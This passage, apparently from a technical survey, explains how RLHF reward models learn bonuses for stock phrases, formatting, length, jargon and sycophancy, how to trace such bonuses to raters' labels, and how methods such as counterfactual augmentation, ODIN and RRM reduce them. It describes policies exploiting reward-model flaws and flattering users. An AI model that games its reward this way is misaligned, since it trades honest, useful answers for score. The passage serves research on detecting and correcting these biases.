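One feature that raised the reward was active on "No problem!", but only after "Thank you". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement that France's capital is Paris raised its score. Other features responded to "You're right" and "I stand corrected", and an answer could score much higher just by saying that the user was right and the model was wrong. One feature that lowered the reward responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Several others responded to parts of web addresses.

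These features explained only some of the differences in score. When the researchers removed four features connected with "Thank you. No problem!", the bonus disappeared completely in only two of the variants they tried. Removing the features for "You're right" also left part of that phrase's bonus. Some of the effect presumably comes from other features, other layers, or activity the autoencoder failed to capture. Autoencoders for the later layers, which are closest to the score, were generally harder to interpret.

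The choice of data limits this method just as it limits the search by guessing. Riggs and Brinkmann looked only at the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, in which the scores of the chosen and rejected answers differed most. A phrase with a bonus of 0.4 would rarely push a pair into that group, although a bonus of that size is enough to make the phrase spread. A phrase that appears nowhere in the text can't activate any feature. The reward model was also weak, and Riggs wrote that he would be very surprised to find the same flaws in ChatGPT's reward model.

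Later projects select internal features by comparing groups of answers or reasoning steps. *SAFER* (2025) uses chosen and rejected answers to safety questions and keeps the features given the top rating for relevance to safety. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) compares reasoning steps that exploit the reward model with normal ones and picks out features whose activity differs significantly between them. Both need someone to sort the examples first, which is difficult when the fault is unknown. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that accompanies unstable preferences and proposes, as future work, monitoring it while a policy trains. This could give warning of a spreading habit before anyone had named the phrase.

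A reader of Riggs and Brinkmann's post asked whether the autoencoders had been necessary. He wrote that people at AI companies already look through highly scored answers, notice that many say "thank you", and test the phrase's effect by adding it to other answers. Another reader counted strings in the training data. Web addresses beginning with "https://" appeared only in the chosen answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940, which is enough to explain why the reward model gave them lower scores. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable internal features that raised the reward, but found this less fruitful than their own search.

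Riggs replied that internal features can also show what else an edit has changed. Someone who shortens an answer to test for a length bias may accidentally delete a full stop, and this reward model gave higher scores to answers with punctuation. Comparing the active features before and after the edit would reveal the missing full stop, which could not be detected from the two scores alone.

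## Tracing the preference to the raters' choices

A controlled test can show that a reward model gives a phrase a bonus, but not where the bonus came from. Raters may have favoured the phrase, or it may have appeared in answers they chose for other reasons. The reward model may also have had the preference before it was trained on their choices. Researchers can investigate by going back to the preference pairs and first counting how often the phrase appears in the chosen and rejected answers.

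### Counting the phrase in chosen and rejected answers

Every preference pair belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the chosen answer contains the phrase and whether the rejected answer does. The table shows a constructed example for "Hope this helps!" in a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

| | Rejected answer has the phrase | Rejected answer lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer has the phrase | 300 | 1,200 |
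| Chosen answer lacks it | 800 | 97,700 |

Only the mixed pairs, in which one answer contains the phrase and the other doesn't, can be used to estimate the phrase's bonus b. If both answers contain the phrase, b raises both scores equally and cancels out, and if neither does, b isn't added to either score. The answer with the phrase won 1,200 of the 2,000 mixed pairs, or 60%, so b is 0.405, as in the earlier worked example, provided that the answers are otherwise equal.

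It is less reliable to compare how many chosen answers contain the phrase with how many rejected answers do. Here the totals are 1,500 and 1,100. If 10,000 pairs had the phrase in both answers instead of 300, the totals would be 11,200 and 10,800, and the phrase would look almost neutral even though b was still 0.405.

With 2,000 mixed pairs, the 60% figure is accurate to within about 2 percentage points if the choices are independent. They may not be, because a few prolific raters can supply most of a dataset, as they did in Anthropic's early work. Repeating the count for each rater shows whether the preference is widespread or comes from two or three people.

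### What else differs between the answers

The 60% could come entirely from differences between the models that wrote the answers. Suppose raters choose a stronger model's answer over a weaker model's 70% of the time, whatever the closing line. If the stronger model uses "Hope this helps!" much more often, the 2,000 mixed pairs might divide like this:

| Who wrote the answers | Mixed pairs | Answer with the phrase chosen | Share |
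|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model used the phrase, weaker did not | 1,100 | 770 | 70% |
| Weaker model used the phrase, stronger did not | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Same model wrote both answers | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| All mixed pairs | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |

When the same model wrote both answers, the phrase made no difference to the raters' choices. Overall, raters chose the answer with the phrase more than 50% of the time only because the stronger model wrote most of those answers.

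Length can mislead in the same way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. If friendly closing lines appear mostly on longer answers, answers with those lines will win more often even if nobody cares about the lines.

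A developer can restrict the count to pairs in which the same model wrote both answers at similar length, but this discards data. Logistic regression uses all the pairs:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( b × (phrase in A − phrase in B) + c × (length of A − length of B) + s(A) − s(B) )

The phrase terms are 1 if the answer has the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the strength of the model that wrote the answer. If length has no effect, fitting the regression to the table gives b = 0 and a difference in strength of 0.85. Regression can adjust only for recorded differences, so human votes on counterfactual pairs remain the better evidence.

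Reward models seem to detect which model wrote an answer. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM, a dataset of about 58,000 preference pairs with answers from 21 models. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare reward models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. On pairs outside their training data, the reward models did much worse when a rater had chosen an answer from a model that usually lost. They had no access to the models' names, so they must have relied on the text. In later turns of a PRISM conversation, both answers come from the same model, so counting a phrase only in those turns rules out differences in authorship.

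A developer can then compare the bonus in the labels with the bonus measured in the reward model. The numbers in the next table are illustrative.

| Bonus in the labels | After adjustment | Bonus in the reward model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Raters favour the phrase |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | The phrase accompanies answers that raters like |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | The reward model exaggerates a mild preference |
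| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | The preference came from somewhere else, such as earlier training |

### Do raters favour particular words?

Researchers have tested this more directly for vocabulary than for stock phrases. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first identified words that preference training might have encouraged by comparing how two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One was the base version and the other had gone through instruction tuning and DPO. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the tuned one. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, but the size of that increase is very uncertain because the base version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words.

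Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text with more of these words. The tuned model wrote many short abstracts from the same keywords. For each of 30 topics, they chose two abstracts of nearly equal length, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. They excluded notorious words such as "delve", which readers might recognise. Because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, they recruited 400 people there to choose between the paired abstracts. After removing careless participants, they kept 4,039 choices from 213 people.

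The participants chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. This corresponds to a bonus of 0.096, which at a KL weight of 0.1 would raise a phrase's frequency from 1% of answers to 2.6%. The bonus is for a set of words, so the share for any one word is smaller. A preference this weak doesn't easily explain a 29-fold increase, although a lower KL weight or the instruction-tuning examples could have contributed.

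The preference may not be real. The main statistical test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made about 19 of them and all concerned the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tests whether the share differs from zero, when it should test whether the share differs from 50%. Its standard error works out at 1.6 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between 49% and 56%.

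The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. Participants chose the version with more suspect words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" now does. But if raters dislike "nuanced", their choices can't explain why the tuned model uses it so much. Raters who worked before the word became a cliché may have felt differently.

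The experiment provides little evidence about chatbot openers, because the researchers used GPT-4o to delete comments such as "Certainly, here is…" before analysing the text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* applies the same explanation to the "not X but Y" construction, but acknowledges that this is an inference from a study of single words.

### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied tone by giving language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Together the three groups supplied 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers.

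Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The correlation with assertiveness doesn't show that it caused the higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. Refusals may also have affected the ratings, because people dislike them and the cautious instruction raised their share from 3.5% to 24%.

The error judgements are stronger evidence of a bias. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, and more in assertive answers than in cautious ones, even with refusals excluded. Raters might therefore prefer an answer with a line such as "As an AI, I provide objective analysis" because the line makes the rest seem more reliable, though the study did not test fixed phrases. A hesitant self-description would probably have the opposite effect.

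One of the study's sample answers shows how a model can sound confident by describing itself. Asked for an assertive answer about making sloe gin, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, wrote "As a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, I'd be delighted to guide you". Command 52B, a Cohere model that had not gone through RLHF, began "Sure!" and gave a recipe. Llama 2 was also more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, because the models also differed in other ways.

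### When a language model supplies the labels

Many preference datasets use a language model as the rater, so developers should test that model's preferences too. Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers with affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are…", removed the openings, and asked which version each model preferred. GPT-4 Turbo, which is often used as a labeller, preferred the version with the opening in 89% of the pairs, counting ties as half.

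Reward models trained on a language model's labels don't always learn this preference. Zephyr, a model trained by DPO, preferred the affirmative opening only 21% of the time. Its training labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in these labels than in overall judgements, and suggest that the specific criteria may be the reason. The labeller's instructions are therefore worth checking before attributing a bias to the labeller itself.

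### Describing a whole dataset

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method for finding out what raters favour without a list of candidate phrases.

1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one answer's list from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
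2. Have a language model describe each feature in words, using pairs in which it is strongly active. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions don't match the activity.
3. Use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The first two steps, which don't use the raters' choices, show which preferences the dataset could reveal. If paired answers never differ in some respect, no number of votes can reveal a preference about it. For the same reason, pairs with the phrase in both answers are uninformative in the two-by-two table.

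On average over seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance at predicting raters' choices. When raters had explained their choices in writing, the reason matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features chosen at random. The table shows some results relevant to stock phrases.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
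|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Claims it can generate images instead of saying it can't | −3 | 9% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

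Raters in PRISM liked neutral language but disliked refusals to give an opinion. A sentence such as "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" could sound neutral without refusing anything. A reward model trained on such data might favour the sentence for that reason, even if no rater had seen it. In Chatbot Arena, users slightly preferred an honest statement that the model couldn't generate images. A fix for the reward model should preserve this kind of self-description.

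These categories are broad, and the main results of these dataset studies don't include counts of the exact words "As an AI" in chosen and rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues counted seven patterns, including affirmative openings but not self-descriptions. A developer can get the counts for a particular dataset with a text search.

The method could easily miss a single phrase. With only 32 features for a whole dataset, a closing line that appears in 1% of answers is unlikely to get its own feature, and "Hope this helps!" may be counted under a broader one for friendliness. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, including coding questions, and Wang and colleagues found the bonus for "Hope this helps!" on a coding topic, Python debugging. The estimated effects are also correlations, although a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused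 the raters' choices.

### Comparing the labels with the rewards

The raters' choices may not explain everything that a reward model favours. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two versions of a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both had trained on general data about answer quality, but only the second had also trained on Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, which the training was meant to reward, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were possible side effects that the paper calls spoiler features. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to the reward:

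reward = constant for the prompt + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error

Each coefficient β is the number of points a feature adds when the others stay the same. Training on Anthropic's data raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The preference for eloquence therefore existed before this training, and anyone who looked only at the final model might have blamed the wrong dataset. Scoring the same counterfactual pairs with saved versions of a reward model would show when the model started giving a phrase extra points.

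Revel and colleagues also measured how often the reward model disagreed with the raters. The table covers all 160,800 pairs in the dataset.

| Change after training on Anthropic's data | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Came to agree with the raters | 26% | 74% |
| Continued to agree | 48% | 86% |
| Continued to disagree | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed before but not after | 8% | 47% |

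After training on the raters' choices, the reward model still preferred the rejected answer in 26% of pairs, the sum of the last two rows. This rate is a share of the whole dataset, though the abstract could be read as applying it only to pairs where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the raters. In the pairs that the reward model got wrong, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters only 38% of the time. The other 62% includes ties in GPT-4 Turbo's labels as well as pairs where it preferred the rejected answer.

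Revel and colleagues conclude that unclear or inconsistent labels account for some of the disagreement. That is plausible, but two language models can also share a bias. The researchers found that rewriting answers in a more positive tone often increased the disagreement between the reward model and the raters, so cheerful wording could cause some of the model's errors.

A developer can take the pairs in which only one answer contains a stock phrase and check when the reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. If it does so much more often when the rejected answer has the phrase than when the chosen answer has it, the model probably favours the phrase more than the raters did.

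### How little biased data is enough

Even a few hundred pairs can create a strong preference. Zhang and colleagues started with up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every one that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs whose answers differed only in this formatting, and labelled the formatted answer as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in a separate set of 200 pairs.

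| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points, so the difference between the first two figures for bold text could be due to chance, but the rise to 88% could not. At 0.7%, the biased data was at most about 500 pairs. The slight preference for bold text when no biased pairs were added can't have come from mixed pairs in this dataset, because the researchers had removed them all.

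The two-by-two table shows why so few pairs had such a large effect. The formatted answer won every mixed pair, so a larger bonus for formatting always lowered the loss, and the bonus kept growing until training ended. Formatting was the only difference between the two answers, so the reward model could learn nothing else from those pairs. Ordinary data would limit the effect because it includes pairs in which the phrase loses. If a dataset already had 2,000 mixed pairs split evenly, adding 500 that all favoured the phrase would raise its win rate to only 60%. The effect would be larger for a rare phrase, because the original data would contain few examples to counter the new ones.

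Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the biased reward models. Biased examples made up a somewhat larger share of these reward models' training data, at 1.4%, or 2.1% where both formats were involved. Training by DPO on one fixed batch of answers increased the policy's use of the favoured formats. Methods that kept sampling and scoring new answers as the policy changed increased it further. Iterative DPO produced about as much bias in its first round, with 20,000 prompts, as ordinary DPO did with 60,000, and later rounds added more. The researchers report that best-of-n sampling also exploited the biases. The formats tested were bold text and lists rather than phrases, but a policy can add a fixed closing line just as easily.

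### Would more data help?

Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the errors due to chance. With 200,000 mixed pairs from the same two models instead of 2,000, raters would still prefer the response with the phrase in 60% of them, and the evidence for the shortcut would be stronger. New data helps only if the phrase no longer predicts the label, for example because the weaker model now uses the phrase as often as the stronger one.

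A reward model may also memorise exceptions to a shortcut without giving up the shortcut. Verhoeven and colleagues measured this by subtracting two probabilities:

memorisation = P(reward model agrees with the rater, if it trained on the pair) − P(it agrees, if it did not)

A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, has a memorisation score of 0.6. In PRISM, high scores were typical of pairs in which the rater had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. The reward model learned these particular choices but still favoured longer answers on new pairs. A few counterexamples for a stock phrase might likewise improve accuracy on the training data without removing the phrase's bonus on other pairs.

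Pairs that involved disclaimers or the model's comments about itself also tended to have higher memorisation scores in PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as a sign that their reward models readily learned to favour answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorise the cases in which raters preferred a refusal. This pattern is the opposite of a bonus for "As an AI" and suggests that data like PRISM would not produce one on its own.

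The main experiments don't vary the amount of data, so they can't show whether more data would weaken these habits. The researchers repeated a smaller version with a larger model from the same family and reached the same conclusions. They also found an effect of recruitment in a second dataset, Community Alignment, where the reward model did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of those people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics that would account for the result. A developer who adds new raters should therefore repeat the count separately for them, because they may dislike a phrase that the first group liked.

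## Changing the training data or the training objective

A developer who has found a favoured phrase can retrain the reward model on different data or with a different loss. The simplest change is to delete the phrase from the data. Researchers have also added pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is rejected, trained a separate output to capture the feature, and paired answers with the wrong prompts. This last method can work even on a phrase that nobody has identified.

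### Deleting the phrase from the data

In the earlier example of 100,000 preference pairs, the answer with "Hope this helps!" won 1,200 of the 2,000 mixed pairs. A developer can delete those 2,000 pairs or strip the phrase from every answer. Stripping the phrase loses less information because it keeps the raters' judgements of the content in those pairs. Either way, the labels no longer train the reward model to favour the phrase.

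The remaining examples also don't train the reward model to score the deleted phrase neutrally. The phrase's bonus will depend on earlier training and on similar wordings that are still in the data. If answers ending with "I hope that was useful" are still preferred, some of their bonus may carry over to the deleted phrase. OpenAI therefore had good reason to filter out a group of creature words and not just "goblin".

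Stripping self-descriptions from the training data is riskier than stripping other stock phrases. A rater may have chosen an answer because it included the sentence "As an AI language model, I can't see the photograph". Once that sentence is removed, the answer is still labelled as the better one but no longer contains what the rater liked.

The developer can also balance the data. If answers with the phrase won 1,200 pairs and lost 800, deleting 400 of the wins makes the fitted bonus zero, as long as the answers are otherwise equal. But balancing can create a penalty if those answers won 60% of the time only because a stronger model used the phrase more often, and the reward model judges content well enough to give the phrase no bonus. Deleting a third of the wins lowers the odds that an answer with the phrase wins by a third among answers of any given quality, so retraining would produce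 a penalty of 0.405. Testing the reward model on counterfactual pairs first would show that there was no bonus to remove.

*ODIN* (2024), a study of length bias, reports that earlier changes to the training data, including balancing, either made the reward model less accurate or left its scores clearly correlated with length. A stock phrase should be easier to deal with this way than length, since an answer either contains it or doesn't.

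Selecting data for general quality can raise accuracy without removing a shortcut. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) cut a collection of 378,000 preference pairs to about 82,000. Training on the smaller set raised the average score on the RewardBench benchmark from 91.8 to 92.5 for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and from 92.6 to 93.8 for a 27-billion-parameter one. These scores don't show whether either model favoured particular phrases.

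One of Liu and colleagues' selection rules could even strengthen a shortcut. From a set of adversarial safety prompts, they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already got right, because adding the others had reduced general accuracy more than it improved safety. If that rule were applied to the 2,000 mixed pairs, using a reward model that gives "Hope this helps!" a bonus, and the answers were otherwise equal, it would keep the 1,200 pairs in which the answer with the phrase was preferred and discard the other 800.

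### New labels and new instructions

Relabelling the mixed pairs with three votes each would take 6,000 votes. Raters should see both answers with the phrase removed, because people who liked it the first time would probably choose it again. If the win rate of the answers that had contained the phrase then falls from 60% to 50%, the original raters had favoured the phrase, and the new labels correct for this. If the rate stays at 60%, those answers were better for other reasons. The phrase would then still predict the label, so the developer would also have to remove it from the training text.

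A language model could relabel the pairs more cheaply, but the developer should first test the model's preferences. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, favours affirmative openings, so training on its labels could cause the reward model to give a new bonus to "Sure" or "Certainly".

Changing the raters' instructions affects only labels collected afterwards. An instruction to mark down every "As an AI" would penalise useful disclosures. It would be better to ask raters to ignore sentences that could appear in any answer and give credit for sentences that change what a reader would do. Raters don't always comply, though, as Anthropic found when its crowdworkers kept choosing answers with broken links.

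A more thorough approach is to keep collecting votes on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model as new habits appear. *ODIN* notes that this can be costly and works only if the ratings are good and the raters' biases are controlled.

### Measuring five features against human votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues worked on both diagnosing and repairing bias towards five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They made 100 counterfactual pairs for each feature with the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, and collected three human votes on each pair. Most of the questions came from Chatbot Arena or a set about language-processing research. For sycophancy, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

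Four reward models with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork data, chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. Both the models and people strongly preferred structured versions.

Across the five features, the amount of a feature in an answer had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so on average the reward models favoured features that people mildly disliked. The paper calls the features nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, which compares the sizes of the correlations but ignores their opposite signs.

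Three language models acting as judges had similar biases. They chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Relabelling with one of these judges could therefore increase a reward model's preference for flattery.

### Who labelled the Skywork data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs to look for the source of these preferences. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers describe these as human choices, but the list of sources in the Skywork paper shows that people made few of them.

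| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided which answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule about refusals |

Liu and colleagues list WildGuardMix as human-labelled too, but they used a rule to assign its preferences. A refusal won if the prompt was harmful and lost if the prompt was harmless. People's ratings of quality therefore decided the winner in about 9% of the pairs. The four reward models were trained on a slightly later version with about 5,000 fewer Magpie pairs, which hardly changes the share.

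Most of the labels come from ArmoRM's scores. For each Magpie prompt, one Llama model wrote five answers. The answer ArmoRM scored highest became the chosen answer, and the one it scored lowest became the rejected answer. Liu and colleagues suspected that ArmoRM was biased, because it often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models.

The training labels favoured jargon in 54.4% of mixed pairs, which is much closer to the reward models' rate of 47.5% than to the human voters' 20.9%. The reward models may have learned the labels fairly accurately, including an error that was already in them. The comparison is rough because the training pairs also differed in other ways.

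If a stock phrase gained its bonus from data like this, new instructions for human raters would do little to reduce it. A developer should instead test ArmoRM on the phrase. Both answers in a Magpie pair come from the same model, so the phrase can't be winning there because a stronger model wrote the answers that contain it. This doesn't explain the bonus for "Hope this helps!" that Wang and colleagues found, because they audited a later Skywork model trained on a different and much larger dataset.

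### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

The repair that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested is called counterfactual data augmentation. It has four steps.

1. Find training pairs in which neither answer has the unwanted feature.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature.
3. Pair the rewritten answer with the original chosen answer, which remains the winner.
4. Fine-tune the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs, with some ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon.

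Bharadwaj and colleagues report that average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The results varied widely between features. In the table, changes are in percentage points, and voter agreement is scored as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote.

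| Feature | New pairs | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) | Voter agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 71.9% |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 80.7% |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 77.3% |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 74.1% |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 85.7% |

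Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models had chosen structured answers as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. In every new training pair, the answer with the feature is marked as the worse one, so training lowers the reward for that feature even if it is already low. For structure and sycophancy, this moved the reward models away from people's preferences.

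The two rises and the fall for length are not statistically clear, because their intervals include zero. The intervals treat the results before and after the repair as separate samples, but both come from the same pairs, so a paired comparison might have been more precise.

The human votes are also noisy. If three people voted by tossing coins, agreement on this measure would be 75%, or slightly less if some of them voted for a tie. Agreement on length and sycophancy was no higher than that, so many of those majority votes may be close to random, and even a perfect reward model would disagree with a random majority half the time. Agreement was highest for vagueness, which also showed the largest improvement, but the three voters on vagueness were the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

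A single round of training can address several features. With 500 new pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models' skew rate fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. Such examples may be better used to edit a trained reward model's output layer directly, which *HARVE* (2026) reports gives better results than fine-tuning.

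### Using the method on a stock phrase

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test their method on stock phrases, and it works only if the phrase is already known. Once it is, a short script can add "Hope this helps!" to the end of rejected answers, which avoids the risk of a language model changing anything else.

Deciding how many pairs to add is harder. Suppose the developer retrains on the original 100,000 pairs plus the new ones. If the answers in each new pair are otherwise equal, 400 new pairs reduce the bonus from 0.405 to zero, and 1,000 turn it into a penalty of the same size. If the chosen answers already score 2 higher on content, the reward model ranks most of the new pairs correctly despite the bonus, and about 1,700 are needed to reduce the bonus to zero.

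A safer design is to pair an answer with a copy of itself that has the phrase added, and to label the pair a tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

which is lowest when d is zero. Adding 2,000 such ties would reduce the bonus from 0.405 to 0.20, and adding 18,000 would reduce it to 0.04. This takes more pairs, but no number of them can turn the bonus into a penalty.

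The developer can also train the reward model to match how often people prefer a phrase. If people choose the version with "As an AI language model" 35% of the time, weights of 0.35 and 0.65, instead of 0.5 each, would train the model towards that rate. The weights can differ between medical questions and recipes, so that the model still rewards a disclosure where it is useful. If the reward model favours friendly closings in general, the tied pairs should include several closings with different wording.

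### Training a separate output and discarding it

*ODIN* leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Its reward model has two outputs, one meant for quality and one for length. During training, their sum predicts which answer wins, and two further losses keep them apart:

length loss = |correlation of quality output with length| − correlation of length output with length

orthogonality loss = |w_quality · w_length|

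w_quality and w_length are the lists of weights that produce the two outputs. The first loss is lowest when the quality output has no correlation with length and the length output correlates perfectly with it. The second loss discourages the outputs from using the same internal features. After training, the developer discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output alone.

The researchers tested this on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In small comparisons at similar lengths, people preferred the resulting policies to ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

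The near-zero correlation overstates the improvement. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where the chosen answer was longer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where the rejected answer was longer. The chosen answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the new reward model picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary one. A likely reason the bias persists is that the loss measures correlation across answers to many prompts, not between two answers to the same prompt. Counterfactual pairs would better measure how much bias remains.

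The method works only for a feature that a developer can name and measure. For a stock phrase, the developer could replace the length with 1 if the answer contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Rare phrases would be a problem, because the researchers computed the correlations within training batches of 128, separately for chosen and rejected answers. A phrase that appears in 1% of answers would be missing from 28% of such groups and appear only once or twice in most of the rest, so the developer would need to add more examples with the phrase. Forcing the correlation to zero would also remove credit for a self-description that answers the user's question. The researchers leave features other than length to future work.

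### Pairing answers with the wrong prompts

A good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another, but a stock phrase such as "Hope this helps!" fits both equally well. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Skywork researchers, use this difference to make reward models rely less on shortcuts, without having to identify the shortcuts first. Their method has five steps.

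1. Take a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and add the four answers that belong to two other prompts picked at random.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own answers with each of the four others, and label the prompt's own answer the winner. This gives eight new pairs.
3. Pair the four other answers with one another under the same prompt, and label each pair a tie. This gives six more.
4. Have an ordinary reward model predict the labels for a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its probability is wrong by at least 0.2.
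5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the ones kept.

In the example of 100,000 pairs, step 3 would produce about 14,300 ties in which only one answer has the phrase. Keeping all of these in the data would reduce the bonus from 0.405 to about 0.05. With a KL weight of 0.1, the policy would then use the phrase in 1.6% of its answers instead of 37%. The original pairs still leave a small bonus in this example, although Liu and colleagues argue that the new pairs remove the influence of such features entirely.

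Step 4 would weaken the effect. A bonus of 0.405 raises the predicted chance of winning in an otherwise even pair to 60%, when the correct value for a tie is 50%. That error is only 0.1, so the filter would drop the pair. A modest bonus would affect training only through ties in which other differences made the error larger.

The reward model might also learn to ignore the phrase only in off-topic answers. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this concern in an experiment with a stock phrase. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers and trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with their method. An open model then wrote 8 or 64 answers to each new prompt, and the researchers put the phrase at the start of 5% to 50% of them. Best-of-n sampling returned answers with the phrase less often when it used the reward model trained with their method. These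 answers were on-topic, so the correction extended beyond off-topic text.

The planted phrase appeared at random across all kinds of prompts. A bonus limited to political questions would be harder to remove, because most of the shuffled answers would end up under prompts where the phrase got no bonus. The method does have an advantage for self-descriptions such as "I can't see the photograph". The reward model can still prefer that sentence under a prompt about a photograph, while the ties train it not to reward the sentence under a question about soup.

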